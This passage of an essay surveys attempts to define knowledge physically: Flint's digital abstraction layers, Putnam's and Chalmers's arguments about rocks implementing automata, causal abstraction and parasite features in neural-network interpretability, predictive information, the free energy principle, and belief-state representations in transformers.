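Another commenter on Flint's posts recommended keeping the simple definition, on which any object that has mutual information with its environment knows something, and building richer notions on top of it. Information would count as accessible relative to a goal if it made the object better at achieving that goal. If a noise in the street changed a sleeping person's cells but the person never noticed, the cells would carry inaccessible information about the noise.

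If we connect a robot arm to the computer and set the goal of picking up the object at the first attempt, the memory's 3 bits raise the chance of success from one in eight to certainty. The case's 3 bits leave it at one in eight, since nothing connects the marks to the arm. This is the right distinction, but it requires a goal. Flint said he had also come to think that knowledge has a lot to do with usefulness for a goal, and asked how the commenter would define one. If any condition counts as a goal, then "having fresh marks that match the object's place" is one, and the case achieves it very well. The base is easy to define because it leaves the hard part of a physical definition, specifying goals without presupposing agents, to the next level.

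Duck_master tried to use simplicity to supply that level. He proposed that a thing has actionable knowledge of a fact if it contains a representation simple enough for an agent to act on without much difficulty. This excludes a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of its observations, which are scrambled summaries that nobody can feasibly reverse. How much information is there is separate from whether a reader has enough computing power to extract it. He also refers to an agent, which a physical definition would have to explain.

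Flint replied with a different counterexample. Someone who carves the moon's position into a piece of wood over many nights makes a very simple record, but it is not actionable in the way that a textbook on Newtonian mechanics is, even if the textbook is a complicated computer file. This is a problem for mutual information as well as for simplicity. The carvings carry information about the moon's path because the path could have been different in other runs, but the textbook carries none about the laws because they are the same in every run.

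## Digital states and the argument that a rock runs every program

Coarse measurement gets rid of most of the stray marks on rocks, but somebody still has to choose how coarse to make it. In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint proposed making that choice by looking at how the system changes over time. A digital abstraction layer is a grouping of microstates such that the present group alone predicts the next group. If T(s) is the microstate that follows s, and g(s) is the group that contains s, there must be some rule F such that

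g(T(s)) = F(g(s))

for every microstate s. In other words, two microstates in the same group always lead to microstates that share a group.

Suppose a pointer steps through eight positions, from 0 to 7 and back to 0. Grouping the positions into even and odd works because each group always leads to the other. Grouping them into low (0 to 3) and high (4 to 7) fails because position 1 leads to another low position but position 3 leads to a high one.

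The electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, which engineers sort into "high" and "low". Someone who knows whether each cell is high or low knows which instruction the computer will carry out next, and so what the cells will hold afterwards, without knowing where any electron is. Flint's other examples are DNA and the Game of Life. In DNA, the many possible arrangements of a few dozen atoms fall into four groups, the bases A, C, G and T, so each base can store two bits. DNA fits the definition less neatly. A base usually stays the same, so its present group predicts its next one, but what a living cell does with the sequence also depends on much else inside it.

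In the Game of Life, people have built a pattern that runs a second Game of Life inside the first. Each large "cell" consists of many thousands of ordinary cells, and machinery carries signals between the large cells. Someone who knows only which large cells are on can use the usual rules to predict which will be on next. Most other ways of grouping the board's cells don't allow this. For example, if we record only whether each row has an even or odd number of live cells, we cannot work out which rows will be even or odd at the next step.

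The large cells follow their rule only on boards that contain this machinery, and most boards don't. A definition of a layer must therefore specify which microstates the rule has to cover. Much of the argument about rocks depends on that choice.

For a region to learn anything, the definition must also let its next group depend on both its present group and signals from outside. Without such signals, by the data processing inequality, the region's groups could never carry more information about an object's place than they did at the start. A computer that searches for an object learns where it is because its next memory state also depends on input from its camera.

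With that change, a region gains knowledge under Flint's criterion when the mutual information between its digital groups and the environment rises. The searching computer meets the criterion, since its memory cells come to carry 3 bits about the object's location. Flint expected the criterion to rule out the stray marks that photons leave on the computer's case. How such a mark changes depends on the exact positions and motions of the particles around it, so if the case's microstates are grouped by their marks, knowing the current group is not enough to predict the marks a moment later.

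But this excludes only marks that change unpredictably. A scratch or a patch of faded paint stays where it is, so its present state perfectly predicts its next state, by a rule F that changes nothing. If a lamp has faded the paint on the case, the 3 bits about its position are therefore in a digital abstraction layer. We could require the groups to change, but that would also exclude DNA in a freezer and a computer file that nobody edits. Unlike the paint, the file is easy for a computer to use, but the definition of a layer doesn't require this.

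Some groupings satisfy the definition trivially. If we put every microstate into a single group, the present group always determines the next one, but it carries no information because it never varies. If we put each microstate in its own group, a deterministic closed system also satisfies the definition, because F is then just the laws of physics. These groups carry all the information that the microstates do, so the rock qualifies after all. A criterion that requires information in at least one layer therefore admits nearly everything, while requiring it in every layer would admit nothing, because the layer with a single group never carries any.

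### Data recorders and random memory

Flint gave up the criterion because of the data recorder. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner records which of four rooms its owner sits in on each of 100 evenings. Across the runs, the owner's favourite room is equally likely to be any of the four. Each evening the owner chooses it with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Each choice gives about 1.36 bits even to someone who already knows the favourite, so the whole record carries about 138 bits about the owner's evenings. Another vacuum cleaner works out the favourite room from the same notes and then deletes them, keeping only its conclusion, which carries about 2 bits.

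Both machines use ordinary memory cells, so considering only digital states makes no difference. By this criterion, the machine that has worked out its owner's habit has lost about 136 bits of knowledge. Flint accepted that a data recorder accumulates some knowledge, but he found it strange that replacing data with a model derived from them should always count as a net loss. A commenter on the post observed that making a valuable abstraction requires discarding some information.

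A defender could count only information about the favourite room, not about particular evenings. The two machines would then tie at 2 bits. But someone has to choose which information to count, and a tie is still the wrong result if one can come to know something by working it out.

The criterion also fails for self-knowledge, since the mutual information between a computer's digital state D and its own full microstate is the entropy H(D). If the processor has the same circuits in every run, a finished diagram of them is also the same in every run and adds nothing to H(D), but filling a thousand memory cells with the results of coin tosses adds 1,000 bits. Flint's general statement of the criterion has the same problem, because it compares the digital groups with the microstate of the whole system, which includes the region. A computer with a broken camera that stores random numbers would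 then score as well as one with a working camera. Comparing the groups with the environment alone avoids this, but leaves self-knowledge undefined.

### Putnam's seven minutes

Flint's criterion assumes that computers have digital states of a kind that rocks lack. Hilary Putnam had already disputed this in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he claimed to prove that every ordinary open system runs every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. A digital abstraction layer with finitely many groups is such a machine. Putnam was arguing against computational functionalism, the view that having a mind means running the right program. If that view is correct and a rock runs every program, then the rock has a mind.

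In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the proof before disputing it. The example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between states A and B.

1. The rock is never in the same microstate twice, because radiation from natural clocks reaches it all the time.
2. Divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of microstates that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second, and so on up to s7. By step 1, no two sets overlap.
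3. Define physical state a as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and physical state b as being in s2, s4 or s6.
4. Pair a with A and b with B. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does.
5. Being in a also causes the rock to move into b, since its microstate, the laws of nature and the influences that reach it from outside together determine what it does next.

The proof does not depend on this choice of automaton. The table shows two other machines that the rock runs during the same seven minutes. One repeatedly counts to three, and the other searches for an object and finds it on the fifth check.

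| Minute | Rock | Alternates | Counts to three | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | A | 1 | checking place 1 |
| 2 | s2 | B | 2 | checking place 2 |
| 3 | s3 | A | 3 | checking place 3 |
| 4 | s4 | B | 1 | checking place 4 |
| 5 | s5 | A | 2 | found in place 5 |
| 6 | s6 | B | 3 | found in place 5 |
| 7 | s7 | A | 1 | found in place 5 |

If this rock is too far away for the object to affect it, its state carries no information about the object. The rock goes through the same seven sets and ends in "found in place 5" even in runs where the object is in place 2. A definition of knowledge based on mutual information therefore gives the sensible result that the rock does not know the object is in place 5.

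The answer changes for the computer's case, because light from the object leaves the case in different microstates depending on where the object is. We can label all the microstates that the case reaches when the object is in place 2 "found in place 2", and do the same for the other seven places. The case then ends every run in the correct state and carries all 3 bits. If we may group microstates in this way, the stray marks that Flint wanted to exclude count as digital states.

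John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, though in less detail. He claimed that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him runs the word processor Wordstar. He concluded that computation is not intrinsic to physics, so a system computes only relative to an observer who describes it as computing. If he is right, a physical definition of knowledge cannot use digital states unless it also defines the observer.

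### Clocks, dials and recorders

Chalmers objected that Putnam's rock just happens to go from a to b. To run the automaton, it would have to go from a to b however it got into a. If a passing lorry had shaken the rock at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a microstate outside all seven sets. Step 5 avoids this problem only by taking as given everything that reaches the rock during the following minute, which Chalmers considers illegitimate.

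An automaton may also have rules for states that it doesn't visit on a particular run, such as "C leads to D". Nothing in Putnam's construction corresponds to C. He reproduced only a trace, the list of states that the automaton goes through on one run. The equation for a layer, g(T(s)) = F(g(s)), holds for the microstates that the rock actually passed through, but not for the others it might have been in.

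Chalmers went on to show that a system needs only a clock and a dial to meet this objection. The clock reliably goes through a sequence of new states, and the dial stays wherever somebody sets it. A mark on a rock can serve as the dial. Suppose an automaton alternates between A and B or between C and D, depending on where it starts. We label the clock's successive states A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and C, D, C, D and so on when it is at 2. If the dial is at 1, the system never visits C or D, but it would have started in C and gone on to D if the dial had been at 2, so the rules for unvisited states hold as well.

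The same method works for any automaton without inputs, which is what Flint's original definition of a layer describes. So for every finite rule F, a rock with a clock attached has a layer that follows F, at least for as long as the clock keeps reaching new states.

Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind. Adding inputs helps, because a machine must then respond differently to different signals, which a clock with a dial does not do. But he found that a system runs every automaton that gives the same outputs as it does for the same inputs, as long as the system has a dial and an input memory, which keeps a separate record for every possible sequence of inputs. For example, one automaton might always print zero, while another might calculate whether each number it receives is prime and then print zero anyway. A device that always prints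 zero runs both if it has a dial and records its inputs.

This result helps explain why digital layers could not deal with data recorders, since an input memory is a data recorder. Suppose the recording vacuum cleaner has stored a list of rooms, one for each evening. We can group all possible lists by their tally, which is the number of times each room occurs. Each new tally depends only on the previous tally and that evening's room, so these groups form a digital abstraction layer with inputs. The favourite room usually follows from the tally, so the recorder has a layer that holds the other machine's conclusion, even though the recorder has never counted anything.

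To exclude such cases, Chalmers required states with independent parts. In his combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of values, and each value must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The rules must hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur. Suppose a machine has two parts, x and y, and x must next take the value that y has now. If each part of a recorder keeps only its own list of inputs, changing the list in y doesn't affect the next list in x, so no way of grouping the lists can make x take y's previous value.

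A recorder could get around this if every part copied the contents of all the parts at every step. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer. No realistic system could do that, so Chalmers was content to say that his account works for physically possible systems. He still thought it should exclude such a recorder in principle, and suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, but left the details open.

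He also suspected that requiring separate regions is too strict. A computer with virtual memory may move a value from one place to another and keep track of it with a pointer. But dropping the requirement altogether would let a machine with no internal parts count as one with many.

Chalmers's account deals well with the claim that a wall runs Wordstar, but it does much less to rule out the claim that a wall stores data. A hundred scratches in separate places on a wall form a combinatorial state automaton in which every part keeps its current state, and the same is true of the bits on a hard disk in a drawer.

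Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argued for a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite period every open system runs the trace of an automaton executing a program. Chalmers agrees that a trace is easy to find, so their disagreement is about whether the states a system never visits matter. Bishop's view has some appeal when the subject is the mind. Chalmers mentions a puzzle from Tim Maudlin, who asked whether blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could change the system's conscious experience. For knowledge, Chalmers's view looks stronger, since mutual information already compares what happens on different runs.

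### Restricting the groupings

Many people first object to Putnam that being "in s1, s3, s5 or s7" is not a natural physical state. Chalmers did not rely on this objection, because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Newman raised the same difficulty about relations in his objection to structure.

Simplicity looks like a more promising way to choose between groupings. To specify a memory cell's groups, we need only a voltage threshold, and the same threshold works for every cell at every moment. For Putnam's rock, we need a new label for each minute, so a program with a million steps would require a million labels, and we have to run the automaton to find out what they should be. But the simplest grouping puts every microstate in one group, so a definition must weigh simplicity against how much the grouping captures. It must also fix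 the language in which simplicity is measured, because someone could make a complicated grouping look simple by inventing a word for "in s1, s3, s5 or s7".

Mechanistic accounts of computation, the subject of a chapter in Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation*, also require that computing be a function of the mechanism. This excludes the wall said to run Wordstar, since running Wordstar is not its function, but still counts a memory chip, whose function is to store bits. A physical definition of knowledge that used this requirement would no longer have to define digital states, but it would have to define functions without mentioning designers. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) objects that mechanistic accounts still mistake a useful computational description for part of the physical reality it describes.

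One can also accept Putnam's conclusion and deny that it matters. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that even if every system runs every program, the claim that a system runs a particular program can be far from trivial once the context fixes a way of regarding the system. This reasonably describes what engineers do with a laptop, but it is less help to someone testing Flint's shipping container, who doesn't know the right way to regard the contents.

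### Matching neural networks to algorithms

Researchers who study neural networks face a practical version of Putnam's argument. They want to know whether a trained network carries out a certain algorithm, and they can measure and change every number inside it. Many use causal abstraction, a way of matching a detailed system to a simpler one so that interventions on both have corresponding effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer it as an account of what it is to run a program. Their basic condition is

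τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network and H is the algorithm. An intervention i on the network corresponds to an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. We can therefore intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm and run that, and get the same answer. This resembles the equation for a digital abstraction layer, but it covers interventions as well as normal operation, much as Chalmers wanted.

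Networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually redescribe the neurons' activations before grouping them. Geiger and colleagues make their account relative to a class of permitted redescriptions. In one earlier experiment, no direct grouping of neurons matched the algorithm that psychologists had proposed for a task, but rotating the activation space revealed a match.

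Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any one-to-one redescription is allowed. They proved that any network then matches any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer of the network.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.
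- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to pair with the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

Different inputs leave different activations at each layer, so the redescription can recover the input from the activations, compute the value that the algorithm would have at that point, and treat that value as a variable of the network. After an intervention, it can select activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting and note that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a redescription from limited data.

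They then tried to learn some redescriptions. Their method runs the network on two inputs, replaces one variable in the first run with its value from the second, and checks whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two match. They compared using no redescription, linear redescriptions that amount to rotations, and flexible non-linear ones that were themselves neural networks.

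In one task, a small network received four objects and had to determine whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. The candidate algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Accuracy fell substantially in the network's third layer with linear redescriptions, but was nearly perfect in all three layers with non-linear ones. Non-linear redescriptions also gave over 80 per cent accuracy in an untrained network with random weights. For one other algorithm, which copies the first object before computing the answer, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent in every test, probably because the non-linear redescriptions used were not powerful enough.

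The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm they tried to match to the models has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Non-linear redescriptions matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex redescription gave almost perfect accuracy at every stage, so the match is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

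Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice a dilemma. Linear redescriptions avoid this triviality but may miss variables that a network encodes in some other way. Non-linear redescriptions could find those variables, but they might find them in any network. In the language model experiment, linear redescriptions came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, which suggests that the match depends on what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues shared that intuition but could not justify it formally. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a variable that affects behaviour has a non-linear encoding, although there are examples in small recurrent networks. This is a reason to start with linear redescriptions, but it does not explain why physics should favour them.

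Testing a redescription on new cases provides some protection, because a redescription that amounts to a list of answers should fail on cases that aren't on the list. Putnam's labels, for example, can't be used to predict what the rock will do after 12:07. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and a completely different set for testing, accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the most fruitful way to approach the question.

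### Spurious features under linear maps

Later work found that even linear redescriptions can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment in which a neuron is added to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The neuron registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear redescription can nevertheless combine this neuron with the direction in the activations that controls the verb's number. Interventions on the combined variable then make it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are". The paper calls such a variable a parasite feature.

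The researchers found a parasite feature for this nonsensical rule in a real model, Pythia-1b, using a redescription only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They found another in Llama-3.1-8B for a more plausible hypothesis, that the model adds two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. Adding 27 and 64 involves a carry, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such interventions usually worked on sums that the researchers had kept out of training, so testing on new examples of the same kind doesn't rule out parasite features.

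Removing the supposed carry variable was more revealing. The model normally got 99.1 per cent of the sums right. It still got 98.8 per cent right when the researchers deleted the two dimensions identified as containing the variable, and about 99.1 per cent when they deleted two random dimensions. If the model relied on the identified dimensions to carry the one, deleting them should have made it do much worse. Sutter and colleagues do not treat this as proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for removed parts.

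Tighter limits on the redescription may reduce the problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses linear maps of bounded norm, which cannot magnify small differences in the activations. But *Parasite Features* also proves, under stricter assumptions, that parasite features can arise even with rotations, which do not magnify differences at all.

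## Success at prediction

The vacuum cleaner that stores a hundred evenings of its owner's habits carries far more information about the past than the one that has kept only the favourite room, but no more about where the owner will sit tomorrow. So perhaps a definition of knowledge should count a system as knowing about its environment to the extent that it predicts what the environment will do.

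This could mean that the system issues correct forecasts. Or it could mean only that the system's present state carries information about the environment's future,

I(Yₜ; Xₜ₊ₖ) > 0

where Yₜ is the region now and Xₜ₊ₖ is the environment k steps later. By this second version, which we can call predictive information, a system may know something without ever announcing it.

### The textbook and the tide table

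Flint's textbook on Newtonian mechanics does not produce predictions, even when someone asks it questions. If knowledge requires producing predictions, the book contains no knowledge, though it seems to contain a great deal.

A printed tide table does better than the textbook. It lists the time and height of every high water at a harbour for a year, which amounts to about 700 correct forecasts if printed statements count. But someone with the textbook and enough data about the Moon, the Sun and the harbour could work out the tables for this year and next, so it is odd to credit the table with knowledge and the textbook with none. The table also stops making forecasts when the year ends, even though it hasn't physically changed. If a forecast must instead be an answer the system works out on request, neither the table nor the textbook qualifies. The textbook would qualify if it were paired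 with a reader who derives forecasts from it, but then the definition must say how clever the reader may be.

Correctness is also too easy to achieve. A card that reads "no earthquake here tomorrow" is right almost every day in almost every town, because earthquakes are rare. This version also assumes that the marks on the card and the table have content.

### Predictive information and the warm stone

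Predictive information does not depend on sentences, and it handles the two vacuum cleaners better than earlier criteria did. The four rooms are equally likely overall, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about tomorrow's room. Knowing the favourite reduces this to 1.36 bits, so the full record and the conclusion alone each carry about 0.64 bits about tomorrow's room. Each carries about 2 bits about all future evenings taken together. Nobody has to decide beforehand that the favourite room is what matters, because it matters only insofar as it helps predict those evenings.

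The machines still score the same. A definition would have to penalise memory that doesn't help with prediction in order to rank the second machine higher. Physicists have calculated how much energy such memory uses.

A stone in a yard is a worse problem for defining knowledge as success at prediction. Suppose the air is warm in half the runs and cool in the other half, and nine times out of ten it is the same an hour later. If the stone's temperature matches the air now, the stone carries 0.53 bits about the air an hour from now, as much as the camera that is wrong one time in ten carries about the coin. Any lasting trace of a lasting condition meets the definition in the same way.

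Looking ahead does filter out some information. If the region has no effect on its environment, it can be informative about the future only through the environment's present, so by the data processing inequality

I(Yₜ; Xₜ₊ₖ) ≤ I(Yₜ; Xₜ)

For complete microstates, though, the filter may remove nothing. In classical mechanics, the present and later microstates of an isolated environment determine each other, so the two sides are equal. The orbiting rock then counts as knowing as much about humanity's future as about its present. The filter works only if we describe the environment coarsely or let outside influences disturb it.

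A region that acts on its environment can also predict an event by causing it. The length of a burning fuse carries information about when the explosion will happen, but the fuse has little if any knowledge of explosions. Conversely, a photograph of a demolished house may carry almost no information about the future but still seems to preserve knowledge of how the house looked.

### The free energy principle

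Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, has tried to derive something stronger than correlation from physics. According to his free energy principle, the internal states of a system with the right kind of boundary hold what *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) calls "Bayesian beliefs" about external states. The boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of states b such that

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

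for external states η and internal states μ. Anyone who knows the blanket state learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. The blanket has sensory and active parts. In the cycle that *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) describes, external states influence sensory states, which influence internal states, which influence active states, which influence the outside again.

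In the stone example, the core is the inside, the surface is the blanket and the air is the outside. We will pretend for now that the condition holds. We will also suppose that when the surface is at 10 °C, the core and the air both average 10 °C, and when the surface is at 20 °C, the core averages 15 °C and the air 22 °C. We can then pair a core temperature of 15 °C with an air temperature of 22 °C. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) calls this pairing the synchronisation map. On Friston's reading, a core at 15 °C encodes the belief that the air is at about 22 °C. The belief is a whole probability distribution, and *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) stresses that internal states encode its parameters and do not track external states directly.

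The principle then says that internal and active states tend to change in whatever direction lowers the quantity

F = −ln p(s, a, μ) + D[q(η | μ) ‖ p(η | s, a, μ)]

Here s and a are the sensory and active states, and p is the system's long-run distribution. The first term is large when the system is in an improbable state. D measures how far the encoded belief q is from the correct conditional distribution of the external states, and is zero only when they are equal. A system that reduced D to zero would hold exactly the beliefs given by Bayes' rule. F is called free energy, but it is not the free energy of physics.

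Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found gaps at several steps of the original 2013 derivation. Some papers define the blanket by which states influence which, and others by the conditional independence above. Biehl and colleagues gave examples to show that neither definition implies the other. The stone shows why the first does not imply the second. All heat reaches the core through the surface, but the core retains warmth from earlier hours, and earlier air temperatures help predict the present one, so the core and the air are not independent given the current surface temperature.

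Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the central lemma, which says that the equations of motion can always take this form. Even where the lemma holds, it shows only that D stops changing as the internal and active states vary. A constant error can still be large, as with a clock that is always an hour slow. If q may depend on the sensory and active states as well as the internal ones, the lemma is trivially true, because we can then define q as the correct distribution. Biehl and colleagues did not claim to have ruled out the general idea.

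Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the conditions on the simplest suitable systems, with weak couplings and linear equations. The conditions held only in a very narrow range, which required a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have. Aguilera and colleagues also object that the derivation uses the average rate of change over every occasion when the blanket is in a given state. If two stones both have a surface at 20 °C, one may have a core that is about to cool after a day in the sun and the other a core that is about to warm after a night in a cellar, and the average describes neither. Later versions of the principle claim only that inference appears on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population maximises its fitness on average, which tells us little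 about what any one animal will do.

Friston and two co-authors answered the first critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). They illustrate a simple arrangement that does produce a blanket, in which sensory states do not act directly on internal states and active states do not act directly on external ones. But Biehl and colleagues doubt that such states should be called "sensory" and "active". *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) defends the principle more generally by calling it "(almost) tautological". It describes things that meet a certain definition, much as the principle of least action describes mechanical systems, and experiments can test only whether it applies to a given class of things.

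That is a reasonable defence of a piece of mathematics, but it gives up on using the mathematics to define knowledge. If the principle applies to everything with a boundary, stones have beliefs and the definition is again trivially satisfied. If it applies only under the strict conditions, it may well exclude brains. It also leaves little room for false beliefs, because the synchronisation map comes from the true statistics of the system and its surroundings, so a core at 15 °C "believes" whatever air temperature tends to go with it.

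### Reading a machine as a Bayesian reasoner

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, separated the beliefs from the true environment. Their machine has a state y, receives an input s, and moves to a new state y′, perhaps at random. To interpret it, we choose a set of hypotheses h, a model φ(s | h) of how likely each input is under each hypothesis, and a map ψ(h | y) that assigns every state a degree of belief in each hypothesis. The interpretation is consistent if

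ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) = P(s | y) ψ(h | y′)

whenever input s can take the machine from y to y′. P(s | y) is the probability that the machine, on this interpretation, gives to receiving s. The equation is Bayes' rule, with the old state supplying the prior belief and the new state the updated one. (This is the version for hypotheses that don't change over time. They also give one for a changing hidden state.)

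One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one when it receives a plus and down by one when it receives a minus. We can read it as trying to find out which of two coins produces its inputs, one that gives a plus 75 per cent of the time or one that does so 25 per cent of the time. If it starts at 0 with even odds, then by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of the first coin are 3ᵏ to 1 when the counter stands at k. On this reading, it is 75 per cent confident in the first coin at 1 and 90 per cent confident at 2.

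The inputs don't have to come from a coin. Consistency depends only on the machine's dynamics, so its beliefs can be coherent but false. A definition of knowledge needs to allow for such beliefs, and the free energy principle made that difficult.

However, the same counter has other consistent readings. If one coin gives a plus 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the odds are 9ᵏ to 1, and a counter standing at 1 represents 90 per cent confidence. Nothing in the counter determines which pair of coins is the right one. Virgo and colleagues make a similar point with a machine that counts pluses and minuses separately, each from 1. After two pluses it stands at (3, 1). If we read it as estimating the unknown bias of a single coin, it gives a 75 per cent chance of another plus. If we instead use the difference between its counts and read it as choosing between the 75 and 25 per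 cent coins, it gives a 70 per cent chance. The same physical state therefore gives two different forecasts. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a designer's intention or natural selection might settle which reading is right, but those lie outside the machine.

The conditions do exclude some systems. Every machine has a trivial reading with only one hypothesis. A machine with finitely many states has only trivial readings if every input can take it from any state to any other, however rarely, because its beliefs must then be the same in every state. This would exclude a stone if random fluctuations could change its temperature by any amount, and it would also exclude a brain with similar noise. Virgo and colleagues expect that conditions for approximate reasoning exist, but do not give any.

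### Belief states inside a transformer

The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has said that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) well means understanding the reality that produced it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested a precise version of this claim on transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

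The training data came from hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a token at each move. One simple process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An ideal observer who knows the process but not where it is in the cycle starts by giving each of the three positions a probability of one third. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer knows that the random digit does not come next, and gives the other two positions a probability of one half each. The next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, just as it was at the start. But the digit after that is a 1 with probability ¾, compared with ½ at the start. So two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones.

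In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states and three tokens, and the ideal observer's possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues recorded 64 activations at the last layer of a trained transformer and fitted a linear map from them to the correct belief state for each input. The fractal appeared in the map's output. It emerged gradually during training and remained when they fitted the map to 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle. These controls address much of the worry that the map is a redescription that would fit even an untrained network.

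Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. No single layer of the transformer represented them well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer had therefore kept distinctions between belief states that did not affect the next-token forecast.

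Shai and colleagues report that Keenan Pepper found the same patterns in recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. They also mention that Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will find the belief states. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether their networks use the belief states to update their forecasts. Their processes had only three to five hidden states, and for natural language there would be too many belief states to fit in the network without compression.

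This is the best evidence for treating prediction as a mark of knowledge, since training only to predict the next token produced an orderly record of hidden facts. It is less certain what those facts are about, because infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences, and we can't tell from the network's success which one generated them. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent the smallest such process.

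### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. To test whether it had recovered Newtonian mechanics, they then examined how it generalised from small amounts of new data.

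They trained copies of the model further on 100 small tasks. In each task, the correct answer was a simple function of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that represented situations using those quantities should give similar answers when the quantities are similar. This model often gave different answers for nearly identical situations and similar answers for very different ones.

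They also trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, one of which was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had direct access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

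That comparison is a little unfair to the transformer. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so orbits give little indication of it. A planet like Jupiter moves a star like ours by about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, but the model received positions in steps of about 0.014 times that distance. The data might therefore explain the model's failure on mass. But three of the five formulas do not include distance, on which the model had excellent data.

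*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the model failed and compares its predictions to Johannes Kepler's geometric fits, which predict where a planet will go but don't explain why. The simulated planets did not attract one another, so Kepler's ellipses were enough for the task. Architecture also matters. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbital data.

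The results for the board game Othello were similar. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90 per cent of the time. They then gave the networks new tasks in which the answer depended only on the board, and scored how consistently the networks treated different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, with 1 as a perfect score. The transformer scored 0.703, and a transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.708. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one.

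This can be reconciled with what Shai and colleagues found. Two Othello boards with the same legal moves now may have different legal moves later, so a perfect predictor would have to tell them apart, but these networks were not perfect. In the orbit task, even a perfect predictor would not need Newton's law. Training on prediction pushes a network to keep information that affects the sequences it has to predict, but puts little pressure on it to keep anything else.

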